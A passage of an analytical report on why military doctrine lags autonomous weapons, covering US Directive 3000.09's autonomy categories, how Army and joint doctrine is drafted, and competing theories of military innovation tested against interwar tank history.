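# Why defense doctrine lags autonomous capabilities, and what that means for AI governance

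## What doctrine is and what it means for it to lag

Military doctrine is the body of officially approved principles and procedures by which an armed force fights and trains. Officers learn it at staff colleges and units rehearse it in exercises. A commander who has lost contact with headquarters can use it to work out what the rest of the force is probably doing. Holley (2004), a historian and US Air Force general, summed up doctrine in *Technology and Military Doctrine* as "what is officially approved to be taught" about how to carry out a military objective.

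Armed forces often put a new weapon or program into service before they have settled what to teach about it. Doctrinal lag is the time between the first operational use of a capability and the first official doctrine that covers it. In the nineteenth century, the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan wrote, in a passage that Holley quotes, that tactics change only after weapons do, and that the interval is "unduly long". Mahan blamed the profession's conservatism. Holley put more weight on the lack of procedure. In 1978 he found many offices responsible for doctrine, but very little written guidance on how they should collect and analyze experience.

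Drones that steer themselves and software that ranks targets have revived the complaint. Testing it means knowing which official text lags, and behind what.

### Strategy, concept, doctrine and directive

A defense strategy is a government's published statement of military goals and priorities. For Holley, strategy concerns what to do and doctrine concerns how to do it, so losing an ally can overturn a strategy overnight but leave doctrine much as it was. An operating concept is a conjecture about how a force might fight some years ahead, which staffs test in war games and exercises. A policy directive is a defense ministry's binding internal rule on what its people may build or use and who must approve it.

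| Text | Who writes it | Whom it binds | How often it changes | US example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense strategy | Civilian leaders in the office of the defense secretary | The whole department, as priorities rather than procedures | By law, every four years | National Defense Strategy |
| Operating concept | Service staffs who plan the future force | Nobody | Irregularly, as trials come in | Multi-Domain Operations |
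| Doctrine | Mostly officers at service schools and on the Joint Staff | The force, with room for judgment | Every five to eight years for the Army's top manuals | Field Manual 3-0, *Operations* |
| Policy directive | An under secretary's staff; the deputy secretary approves | Every organization in the department | Irregularly: 2012, then 2023 | Directive 3000.09 |

A concept can later become doctrine. Multi-Domain Operations, the idea that forces should combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, began as a concept at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. The command first called it Multi-Domain Battle, according to an official history from Army University Press. Stenson (2021) reported in *Retired GOs help shape tomorrow's Army doctrine* that Army leaders judged it ready for the 2022 edition of Field Manual 3-0 after about five years of learning.

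Doctrine and directives also differ in how binding they are. The official US definition calls doctrine "authoritative" but leaves its application to judgment, and a writer for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, described it as a starting point for new problems. A commander can depart from a manual for good reason without breaking a rule, but a program office breaks one if it fields a weapon without the signatures a directive requires. Directives can also become outdated, so the first edition of Directive 3000.09 required officials to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current (Department of Defense, 2012).

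### How the Army and the Joint Staff write a manual

The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, writes the Army's broad manuals, and specialist schools called Centers of Excellence write the detailed ones. For the 2022 edition of Field Manual 3-0, six retired generals spent a week in May 2021 checking a draft chapter by chapter for faults in logic, organization and content. The staff call this a "murder board" and hold one only for important manuals. The writers expected to spend several weeks making changes before leaders at two higher headquarters read the result. In July the draft would go out to the whole Army for comment, which takes several months. The plan allowed for a second round early in 2022 and publication that June, but the manual came out in October. An earlier edition of Field Manual 5-0, on planning and running operations, took three years, according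 to Roosevelt's *New Army Doctrine Highlights Understanding Complexity*.

The Joint Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) sets out a similar process for joint doctrine, which covers all the services. A lead agent, such as one of the services or a regional command, writes the text. A sponsor on the Joint Staff checks it against the chairman's policies. Working groups seek consensus and can vote if they don't reach it. One Joint Staff director then approves the text and another signs it. In November 2025 the Joint Staff introduced a 300-day schedule for revising a publication and a 100-day schedule for smaller changes.

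Those schedules help where a publication already exists. If no publication covers a subject, a member of the doctrine community must propose one, and the members vote on the proposal at a planning conference that typically meets twice a year. Meanwhile, the Joint Staff can issue a joint doctrine note, a stopgap that does not count as approved doctrine.

Stenson (2026), in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, described the writing of Army doctrine as "traditionally measured in years". Some of that time is labor, which the directorate now tries to cut by giving its writers language models. Finding a historical example could once take days, but a new tool searches hundreds of texts quickly. The models sometimes invent facts, however, and one based a test question on an outdated manual. The person writing the test caught the error only because they knew the subject,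 so people check every line. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, who helped plan the project, spoke of "shaving at the margins". That seems right, since faster drafting doesn't shorten the months in which other commands read and object.

The rest of the delay is by design, because joint doctrine is based on capabilities that already exist and on lessons from operations, exercises and experiments. Holley likewise held that doctrine writers should extrapolate beyond experience only when they must, as with nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026), soldiers received small drones first, and manuals are to follow, based on what they learn.

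### Three categories of autonomy

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current edition of Directive 3000.09. Its categories depend on who selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. One example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which is a small drone that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. In earlier versions, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the operator flew the drone until the final dive, when onboard guidance took over and could keep following the chosen target even without a radio link.

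An autonomous weapon system can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, arguably meets that definition because it detects and attacks enemy radars on its own.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select and engage targets by themselves while a person watches and can stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx, the radar-directed gun that the US Navy has mounted on warships since 1980, works this way when its crew sets it to fire automatically at incoming missiles. Many writers still use the older label, "human-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revised text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the substance did not change.

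Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Anduril's Altius drones can find targets and coordinate attacks under one operator's supervision. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still decides on each engagement, so a weapon that could run as autonomous reportedly runs as semi-autonomous. A new order or software setting could change that without anyone building anything new. The directive partly addresses this by generally requiring the same senior review for a weapon with an autonomous mode as for a purely autonomous one, and by barring commanders from switching a weapon to an unapproved use.

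A weapon's category determines whether it needs that review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment such as missiles. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not require a "human in the loop" either, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed meaning.

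### Where a language model fits

Suppose an intelligence officer uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to read sensor reports and intercepted messages and propose ten targets in order of urgency. The program is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats such systems separately from AI inside weapons because the dangers differ. A common worry about decision support is that people defer too readily to the machine's suggestions.

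On the simplest reading, Directive 3000.09 does not cover the model, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems and the model does not fire anything. None of the directive's requirements for testing, training or doctrine would then apply.

But the directive's list of functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform includes "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", which is close to what the officer's program does. If a network passes the program's list straight to a drone's controls, the program begins to look like a component of a semi-autonomous weapon. The testing rules would then apply, but the senior review would not.

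There is also a weaker argument for the autonomous category. The directive's glossary equates target selection with identifying a target for engagement, and here the model does the identifying. If the officer approves ten names in a minute, the claim that an operator selected them rests on ten clicks. Officials would probably accept the clicks, because the directive sets no minimum time or level of scrutiny. AI agents, programs that carry out several steps toward a goal on their own, are harder to classify. Just Security gives the example of the company Scale AI, which promotes "agentic warfare" with software that would plan, test and execute actions, and says it is unclear which category such software belongs in.

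Software that fits poorly under one directive is still subject to the law of war and other department policies. An oversight gap exists only where no review, test or reporting rule covers a particular use.

### Measuring the lag

A first measurement of lag needs only three dates: first operational use, first doctrine and first binding rule. The doctrinal lag is the time from first use to first doctrine. The time from first use to first binding rule is a separate measure, which is negative if the rule came before the weapon was used.

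Whether Directive 3000.09 lagged depends on which capability it is compared with. The first edition dates from 21 November 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists, 32 years after Phalanx arrived in 1980. Compared with fully autonomous offensive weapons, the directive seems to have come early, because Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed any. Yet Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the US definition includes anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radars and have existed for decades. If those count as offensive autonomous weapons, the directive came late. Comparisons between countries also depend on definitions. Britain's defense ministry until recently reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no such weapons.

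First use can be hard to date. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating fighters in Libya, and some analysts took this to be a fully autonomous attack, which the manufacturer disputes. Doctrine may also cover a capability only in part. The March 2025 update of Field Manual 3-0 instructed soldiers to protect themselves against constant observation and to make first contact with unmanned systems where possible, but a year later the Army had still not published ATP 3-90.51, its techniques manual for small drones. The Army had therefore covered small drones in general principle but not in technique, so anyone measuring the lag in technique could give only a minimum.

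It also matters why doctrine seems to be missing. Perhaps nobody has written any that covers the capability, and the remedy is to write it. It may instead be in a classified publication, which the Joint Staff's procedures allow, and the soldiers concerned may have full guidance that legislators and the public cannot see. Outsiders usually cannot tell these two cases apart, so a lag measured from public texts is an upper limit on the actual lag. Or the rules may exist but people may not follow them, in which case new text will achieve little because the problem is in training, supervision or command.

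Directive 3000.09 requires adequate doctrine to be available before a weapon that goes through senior review is fielded. The Army has been fielding drones first and writing the doctrine afterwards, but this does not break the requirement as long as a soldier selects the targets, because the drones are then exempt from the review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, in which case the requirement does not apply either.

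A short lag is not always good. Authors who write early have few trials to draw on, and doctrine spreads their mistakes to every school and unit that teaches it. Hasty manuals have hurt armies before. Drone tactics also change fast enough that a detailed manual may be out of date when it appears. But waiting causes problems too, since units that improvise separately lack common terms and leave good equipment half used. A year of delay is more useful if units record what works and report it to higher command.

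The case for patience is weaker for directives. Deciding who must sign before the Army buys an attack drone that chooses its own targets takes much less experience than writing down how a platoon should use attack drones.

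## Theories of why armed forces change slowly

Military innovation studies is the academic study of why and when armed forces change how they fight. Most scholars in the field try to explain large changes, such as the rise of the aircraft carrier, and few have written about doctrinal lag as such. But a theory of what finally makes an army change also implies what was holding it back, so each theory predicts when doctrine should come late and what should speed it up.

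### What counts as an innovation

Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck define military innovation as "changes in the conduct of warfare" meant to increase a military's ability to generate power, according to The World's *Unmaking modern strategy* (2022). Horowitz took charge of the Pentagon's new office for emerging capabilities policy in 2022, a year before the department revised Directive 3000.09. The history of the aircraft carrier shows why the two scholars focus on conduct rather than equipment. Britain had a carrier, HMS *Furious*, in 1917. American officers changed naval warfare by working out a new way to use such ships, through experiments at sea and war games between the world wars. They came to see the carrier as a mobile airfield, while others had seen it as a scout for the battleships.

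Other scholars define change differently. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen uses a stricter definition, under which one of a service's main combat arms must change how it fights or the service must create a new arm. In *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (2018), Andrew Gallo looks for change in official documents and defines doctrine as the formal texts that forces use to guide their actions in combat.

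Whether the US Army changed its doctrine in the 1960s depends on which of these definitions is used. It published doctrine for fighting insurgents but kept organizing itself for a conventional war against the Soviet Union. Gallo counts this as a doctrinal change, though one more of principle than practice, while Rosen considers it a failed innovation. An armed force could therefore end its doctrinal lag by publishing a manual and still fight as before.

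### Waiting for a shock

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars to find out how much of their doctrine came from the habits of large organizations and how much was a response to threats from other states.

The organizational part of the argument starts with fear of error. A military that guesses wrong about how to fight may not get a second chance. In 1967, Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force in a single day. Officers cannot reliably test their guess in peacetime, because no exercise reproduces an enemy who is trying to win. They therefore put great value on a settled way of fighting that everyone knows. Lecture notes from a course Posen taught, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, suggest that just before a war "an agreed poor doctrine may be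 preferable to none at all". In 2016, Posen added that doctrine helps officers manage other worries, including domestic politics and the mixed motives of the organization's own members, according to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

Combat officers also have a personal interest in protecting their service's size, wealth and independence, because they have only one possible employer, whereas a doctor can change employers and sometimes countries.

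A military organization that is left alone keeps its doctrine. Posen thought that doctrine could change after a defeat, or when a threat was serious enough for civilian leaders to step in, usually with help from "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas. In the late 1930s, British ministers pushed the Royal Air Force toward fighter defense when its leaders preferred bombers. French politicians mostly left their army alone, and it entered the Second World War with its slow, centrally controlled doctrine of "methodical battle".

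The MIT notes cite the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that armed forces seldom object to a better weapon but have trouble seeing what it implies for tactics and organization. His view helps to explain why weapons arrive before doctrine. Edward Luttwak argues in *Reinventing Military Innovation* that armed forces try to filter out or delay technologies that threaten their institutional structures.

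The US Army's record fits this theory poorly. Jensen (2016) reports in *Forging the Sword* that the Army had rewritten its main operations manual fourteen times since 1945. Gallo counted five changes of doctrine between 1945 and 2001, four of them in peacetime. He concluded that civilian intervention is neither necessary nor sufficient for doctrinal change.

How much this weakens Posen's theory depends on what prompted the changes. The Army adopted Active Defense, its doctrine for stopping a Soviet armored attack in Europe, in 1976, a year after the fall of Saigon and three years after an Arab-Israeli war that had alarmed American officers. Posen can therefore point to both a defeat and a threat. Gallo himself found that perceived threat best explains why doctrine changes. The clearest refutation would be an army that rewrote its doctrine without a defeat, a new threat or outside pressure.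 The nearest American example is the 1993 manual, which followed victory in the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but Gallo judges that it changed principles more than practice. Posen's emphasis on threat has held up better than his emphasis on civilians.

### Promotion as the bottleneck

Rosen disputes the British case. He argues that the Royal Air Force had already built much of the warning and command system for air defense before ministers intervened in 1937, which let it adopt radar quickly. In his view, civilians sped up a change that was already under way.

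Rosen argues that armed forces change through their promotion systems. A few respected senior officers notice a lasting change in the security environment, such as America's new commitments across the Pacific. They form a "theory of victory", an idea of what the next war will look like and how to win it, and break it down into tasks that units can practice. Then they open a route to senior rank for officers who specialize in those tasks. Without that route, ambitious officers avoid the specialty and the idea loses support when its senior backers retire. Civilians can't create that route on their own because they don't run the promotion system. President Kennedy pressed the Army to take counterinsurgency seriously, but advising foreign troops did little for an officer's career, and the Army's priorities hardly changed.

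Rosen's best-known example of success is Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. Aviators at first resented the choice of a battleship officer, but Moffett knew how to win political fights inside the Navy. USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) gives Rosen's figure of 24 years for the whole process, from 1919, when the Navy's General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the fleet published carrier doctrine. This figure overstates the doctrinal lag because it counts from the first discussions rather than from when a ship entered service. Even so, it suggests that the pace of change depends on how long a young specialist takes to become an admiral.

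Rosen held that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime and that war mostly allows smaller adjustments. A major innovation that an armed force completed in a few years of war, without creating new career paths, would contradict his theory. Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that Ukraine has come close to this. Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch in February 2024, two years into the full-scale invasion.

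The example counts against Rosen's timetable more than his mechanism, because a separate branch is an unusually direct promotion path. One of the models for the branch was the unit of Robert Brovdi, who made his name as a drone commander at the front. The two-year figure also counts from 2022, although Ukraine had been at war since 2014. Zhuiko goes further and concludes that Rosen's limits "no longer apply on today's battlefield", but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one country fighting for survival, since armies at peace lack its daily feedback from combat and its fear of defeat.

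### Rivals abroad and at home

In *Engaging the Enemy* (1993), Kimberly Marten Zisk found that a rival's change of doctrine can lead armed forces to revise their own, even without a defeat or civilian pressure. Professional officers study their likely opponents, and they begin to revise their plans when they see that a rival's new doctrine may make those plans fail. Zisk traced Soviet reactions to three Western shifts: the 1960s strategy of Flexible Response, the more limited nuclear options that the United States adopted in 1974, and the 1980s plans for striking deep behind a Soviet advance. These reactions set the general direction of change, but what the Soviet Union then did depended on bargaining among officers, party leaders and, late in the Cold War, civilian analysts.

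Under this theory, doctrine should change soon after a rival's does. The theory would be wrong if officers knew of a rival's new methods and did nothing for years, or if revisions were as frequent when rivals changed nothing. If both sides mainly react, each can wait for the other, and both will lag. Software could prolong the wait, because a foreign intelligence service can count drones in a satellite photograph but can't see from one what the operators have delegated to a program.

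Gallo objects that Zisk treats doctrine as something close to grand strategy. Two of Zisk's three cases concern national nuclear policy, so they are weaker evidence about how fast an army would rewrite a manual on drones.

Competition between a country's own armed services can speed up changes in doctrine or block them. In the 1950s, when defense funding favored the Air Force, the US Army reorganized its divisions for an atomic battlefield. The historian Andrew Bacevich argued in *The Pentomic Era* (1986) that the Army did this partly to prove that it was still relevant. The rivalry produced new doctrine quickly, but the doctrine wasn't good, and the new divisions lasted only a few years.

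Rivalry between services tends to slow change when a capability crosses the boundary between them. The MIT notes cite close air support and the long-range aircraft that Allied convoys needed in the Battle of the Atlantic. General William DePuy, who led the writing of Active Defense, thought reforming one service was difficult enough and did not take on the Air Force too. He made what the notes call a "private treaty", which left everything beyond an agreed line on the battlefield to the Air Force. Once two services have settled a boundary after years of argument, neither wants a new idea that reopens it.

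Branches inside one service compete in the same way. US regulations of 1923 assigned tanks to help infantry advance, and for years infantry officers resisted calls for a separate tank corps. A small drone can scout for infantry, correct artillery fire or attack like an aircraft, so several branches have a claim to it but none has to write its doctrine. If rivalry delays doctrine, capabilities owned by a single branch should get manuals sooner than shared ones, and if they don't, rivalry probably isn't the cause.

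### Culture

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997), a study of French and British doctrine between the world wars, argues that civilians make decisions about the army for domestic political reasons, and that officers then interpret those decisions through their shared beliefs. In 1928 the French parliament cut conscript service to one year. French officers believed that only long-serving soldiers could carry out an offensive, so they adopted a defensive doctrine. Officers with other beliefs could have responded to the same law differently. Kier's argument would be weaker if armies with clearly different cultures responded to the same constraint with the same doctrine.

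According to Gallo, the historian Douglas Porch replied that Kier had confused doctrine with strategy and exaggerated doctrine's role in the French defeat of 1940. Porch wrote that "doctrine per se is neither offensive nor defensive". Germany developed mobile warfare in the 1920s for its own defense, and Hitler later used it for conquest.

Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) covers a case closer to autonomous weapons. From the 1970s, new sensors, computers and guided munitions began to change what armies could do. According to Griffin's summary in *Military Innovation Studies* (2017), Adamsky found that the United States built the technology, but the Soviet Union, which was least able to keep up, was the first to recognize a fundamental change in warfare. Israel was the first to use the new weapons in battle, but saw them mainly as a tactical aid. Adamsky traces these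 differences to strategic culture, the habits of thought that a country's defense establishment has built up over its history.

An American participant gives much the same account in the foreword to CSBA's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), a study by the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalling that the office noticed the Soviet writings in the mid to late 1970s. Soviet theorists were working out the long-term consequences of changes that the American military had started. If Adamsky is right, the country with the best autonomous systems may well not be the first to write good doctrine for them. Evidence that doctrine reliably appears first where the technology does would count against his view.

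Cultural explanations are hard to test. Griffin points out that Kier claims culture has "causal autonomy" and then qualifies the claim, while Adamsky says his account is compatible with explanations based on outside threats. If culture only shapes a response that something else causes, it can be used to explain nearly any delay after the fact. Narrower claims are easier to test, such as those Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider make about how troops view unmanned weapons.

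### The cost of adoption

Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), uses two variables to explain why some innovations spread quickly between countries and others hardly spread at all. Financial intensity is how much money a country must invest to develop and sustain the innovation. Organizational capital is the ability of its armed forces to restructure in the way the innovation requires. The more money and organizational capital an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the less likely a state is to try it.

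*Technology and Military Diffusion*, published by E-International Relations, uses Horowitz's examples to compare the money and reorganization that military innovations require. Carrier warfare requires a great deal of both, and few navies have managed it. Nuclear weapons are enormously expensive but require relatively little reorganization. Suicide terrorism costs almost nothing but places heavy demands on the organization that adopts it. Cheap innovations threaten established powers most because newcomers can afford them.

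Small drones are cheap, but using large numbers of them is an organizational problem, because a force has to train operators, repair aircraft, manage radio frequencies and decide who controls what. Horowitz's argument suggests that drones should spread quickly and doctrine should follow slowly, with the longest delays in forces that find it hardest to reorganize. Money should matter less. A reviewer of Rosen likewise concluded from his cases that innovation is no harder when budgets are tight.

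To test the theory, researchers need a measure of organizational capital that does not depend on whether the force succeeded in adopting the innovation. Otherwise they can attribute every failure to a shortage of organizational capital. In an exchange published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli defended their test of the theory against Horowitz, who had called an organization's size an "inappropriate" measure of such capital. The theory is still a good guide to which innovations will spread slowly, but a weaker guide to which armies will be slow to adopt them.

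### Change from below

In 2006 Adam Grissom sorted research on military innovation into four schools, which Griffin lists as civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within services, and culture. Grissom criticized all four for looking mainly at change from the top. Soldiers in the field also change how armies fight. In the Spanish Civil War, German gun crews turned their 88 mm anti-aircraft guns on tanks. In a 1937 review, the German army rejected the gun for use against tanks, but crews kept using it that way, and it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

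In this theory, the lag is the time an improvised method takes to get from the field into doctrine. A unit finds an answer to a problem that the manual doesn't solve, and neighboring units copy it. Eventually a headquarters notices the method, tests it and writes it down. Holley's complaint that doctrine offices had little guidance on how to collect experience concerns this last step.

Scholars soon questioned whether adaptations made in the field become doctrine. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's work on the British army in Afghanistan, which suggests that when units adapt well on their own, the army as a whole is under less pressure to learn. Nina Kollars studied the armored "gun trucks" that American soldiers improvised to protect convoys, and described the networks behind them as efficient but not sufficient for permanent change. Good improvisation might therefore shorten the lag by giving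 doctrine writers something to copy, or lengthen it by making a manual seem unnecessary. Comparing armies that have a formal system for collecting lessons with armies that don't would help to show which effect is stronger. If these systems made no difference to when doctrine appeared, change from below would explain how soldiers fight but not the timing of doctrine.

### Delays without resistance

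The theories above involve either an obstacle inside the organization or a push from outside it, but doctrine can be late even when everybody wants it. Sickler, in a 2021 dissertation at Arizona State University, argues that existing approaches either play down technology or treat it separately from the social process of innovation. As a result, scholars may mistake a difficult technical question for stubbornness.

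The most obvious cause of slow change is uncertainty about what a technology can do. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, observe that the eventual military use of artificial intelligence is often less apparent than that of earlier innovations such as improved radar. A navy bought a better radar to see farther, but an army that buys a language model may not know whether it will be useful for planning, analysis or clerical work, and the next version may be better at a different job. Rosen thinks the sensible response is to hedge by building several prototypes and delaying mass purchases. American guided-missile programs did this after 1945. Doctrine will, and should, lag while armed forces hedge in this way.

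In Posen's account, officers also respond to uncertainty by holding on to the old doctrine. Researchers can distinguish this explanation from resistance once the uncertainty falls. If trials and combat reports agree on what a drone can do, and the military updates its manual within a normal drafting period, uncertainty was the obstacle. If it doesn't update the manual, resistance is a better guess.

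Secrecy can make doctrine seem to lag when it does not, because outsiders cannot see classified guidance. Armed forces have good reasons to hide how they intend to fight, but also bad ones. For example, the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, put great effort into keeping its war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials, according to the MIT notes. Secrecy might also delay the doctrine itself, because fewer people can read a classified draft and object to it. Legislators with the right clearances could check whether secrecy explains the lag for a particular weapon by asking whether classified guidance existed and when it took effect.

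Drafting an Army manual can also take up to three years, so a lag of that length can be explained without a theory of bureaucratic conservatism. A ten-year lag does need such a theory, unless the first few years passed before anyone proposed a manual. In that case, the delay in proposing it needs explaining.

Explanations of any particular case should start with these plain causes because they are the easiest to check, but researchers have mostly started with resistance to change.

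### Weaknesses in the evidence

Vague definitions are the most basic problem. Gallo complains that political scientists conflate doctrine and strategy. Kier never defines doctrine, and neither does Rosen, though at least fourteen of the twenty-one innovations in his book involved major changes to it. Researchers measuring how long doctrine lagged can't simply take dates from these studies, because the dates may refer to a strategy, a new unit or a way of fighting that no manual yet described.

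A second problem is that scholars tend to start with large, successful changes and work backward to the causes. Finding an influential patron behind every successful innovation doesn't prove that patrons matter, because the ideas that failed may have had patrons too. Rosen did include two failures, counterinsurgency in the US Army and carrier aviation in the Royal Navy, and found no lasting promotion path in either. That is the right kind of comparison, but two cases are very few. Scholars also tend to count only improvements as innovations, which excludes the harmful changes that Kendrick Kuo has argued are possible.

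Griffin adds that the schools rarely compete. Their members present each theory as a supplement to the others, so no theory has to be rejected. He links this to the field's closeness to its subject. Many of its scholars are serving or former officers, or teach them, and much of the best recent work depended on the access Western armed forces gave researchers during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Such scholars want to give useful advice and have less reason to test a theory until it fails. Gallo proposes combining several causes, arguing that single-cause explanations fail. That probably describes the world better, but it also makes a wrong theory harder to detect, because with a handful of cases and half a dozen causes, some combination will always fit.

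Almost all the cases also involve technology that changed slowly. An aircraft carrier stayed roughly the same ship for decades while the Navy considered how to use it. None of the classic studies concerns a weapon whose behavior a supplier can alter with a software update.

### What each theory predicts

Several explanations may hold at once, so the useful cases are those where their predictions differ. War should shorten the lag if Posen or Grissom is right, but Rosen would expect it to help much less. Posen would expect a presidential order to matter a good deal, while Rosen would expect its effect to depend on who gets promoted. If the drafting cycle is the main cause, neither war nor orders should make much difference unless they also shorten the rounds of review.

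| Explanation | What shortens the lag | Who drives the change | What to expect with autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar routines, Posen | Defeat, a new threat or civilian pressure | Civilian leaders and dissenting officers | Units add drones to existing methods, and doctrine changes after a shock or a political order |
| Promotion paths, Rosen | An early career route for specialists | Respected senior officers | Doctrine matures as drone specialists reach senior rank, sooner where they have their own branch |
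| A rival's doctrine, Zisk | A visible change in how a rival plans to fight | Officers who study the rival | Revisions cluster after a rival publishes or demonstrates new methods |
| Culture, Kier and Adamsky | A good fit between the technology and existing beliefs | Officers, guided by shared beliefs | Countries with similar systems write different doctrine, and the technical leader may not write first |
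| Rivalry between and within services | Competition for a mission that nobody owns yet | Services and branches seeking money and missions | Manuals come early for uses inside one branch and late for uses that cross branches |
| Cost of adoption, Horowitz | Low cost and little need to reorganize | Forces that can restructure themselves | Cheap drones spread fast, while doctrine for using them in large numbers comes slowly |
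| Change from below, Grissom | A system for collecting what units learn | Soldiers and junior commanders | Units share informal methods well before a manual appears |
| Uncertainty about the technology | Trials and combat evidence | Testers and doctrine writers | Doctrine follows soon after the evidence settles, and comes first for narrow, predictable systems |
| Secrecy | Declassification, where only the public text is late | Officials who control classification | Cleared readers find guidance that the public cannot see |
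| Drafting cycle | Fewer or faster rounds of review | Doctrine centers and the commands that comment | Lags of about one to three years, whatever the weapon |

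## Historical cases before autonomous weapons

Five changes in how armies and navies fought, from the first tanks to the last decade of the Cold War, allow a rough test of these theories. Doctrine sometimes came years after the weapon, sometimes came before it, and sometimes came quickly but turned out to be wrong.

### Tanks in Britain, France and Germany

Britain sent the first tanks into battle in September 1916. By 1918 its army had learned to combine them with artillery and infantry. Artillery silenced the enemy's guns, and infantry advanced behind a moving curtain of shellfire with help from the tanks. This became British doctrine after 1919, according to *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021), a conference draft by a political scientist at the US Naval War College. The doctrinal lag was therefore only about three years, but the army later replaced this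 doctrine with a less effective one.

Germany developed its tank doctrine before it had tanks. The Versailles Treaty of 1919 barred it from owning any, so its officers worked mainly with dummy vehicles and at a secret school in the Soviet Union. By 1932, Kuo writes, they had settled on using tanks as one part of a mechanized force with its own infantry, artillery and engineers. Germany formed its first panzer divisions in 1935.

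Scholars disagree about how new this was. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Culture Does Matter* (1999) attributes the victory over France in 1940 largely to changes in the German army's culture under Hans von Seeckt in the early 1920s. Kuo sees more continuity, arguing that the panzer divisions used a faster version of the infiltration tactics of 1918 and that most of the army still moved on foot, by horse and by rail. Tuck (2023), who teaches strategic studies at King's College London, points out that the German army used more horses in the Second World War than the British army did in the First.

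France had a clear lead in tanks and motor vehicles in the 1920s, according to *A Clash of Military Cultures*, a comparison of the French and German armies. But French officers expected the next war to resemble the later stages of the last one, according to History of War's review of *The Seeds of Disaster*, Robert Doughty's book on French doctrine. The cavalry formed a mechanized division in the mid-1930s, but the army formed its first heavy armored divisions only in January 1940, after Germany had overrun Poland.

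Posen and Kier disagree about why France held on to a slow, defensive way of fighting. Posen points to politicians' neglect of the army's methods and to France's weakness. France needed allies against Germany, and a defensive doctrine gave them time to arrive and share the burden. Kier points instead to the 1928 law that cut conscript service to one year.

The order of events is a problem for Kier's argument, because the French manual of 1921 already put firepower and carefully prepared attacks first, seven years before the one-year law. Kier can reply that the army still planned to advance into Germany during the 1920s and gave this up afterward. That may be true, but then the law explains a change in strategic plans better than it explains how French battalions fought.

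The French case is difficult for Posen too. In 1935 Paul Reynaud, a member of parliament, proposed the professional armored force that Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, had been urging. Posen expects doctrine to change when a maverick officer finds a civilian patron, but parliament rejected the plan. He can explain why French doctrine did not change without civilian intervention, but he has more trouble explaining why civilians did not intervene as the German threat grew. The better defense of his account is that France did respond to the threat, by looking for allies. Posen found balance-of-power theory, which concerns how states react to threats, more useful than organization theory in comparing the three countries.

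It is also unclear how much French doctrine contributed to the defeat. Porch, in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, argues that France and Britain lost because they executed their doctrines badly. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* lists faulty doctrine and policy as one of six major reasons that writers usually give, along with defeatism and poorly trained reserves. The six-week collapse is therefore weak evidence that rewriting doctrine faster would have saved France.

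### Kuo's case against haste

The British army took the opposite course from the French and suffered for it. Kuo (2022) draws on this contrast for the main argument of *Dangerous Changes*, that slowness can be prudent. Kuo holds that innovation is most likely to harm an armed force whose commitments exceed its resources, because the force cuts existing capabilities without clear evidence that the new ones work.

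In the 2021 draft, Kuo argues that a force with either growing duties or a shrinking budget can usually experiment patiently, but a force with both is in a "wicked mismatch". Its officers doubt that they can do their job and worry about their place in national defense. The force then considers radical proposals it would normally dismiss, enthusiasts read thin test results generously, and the change is adopted before anyone has answered the critics.

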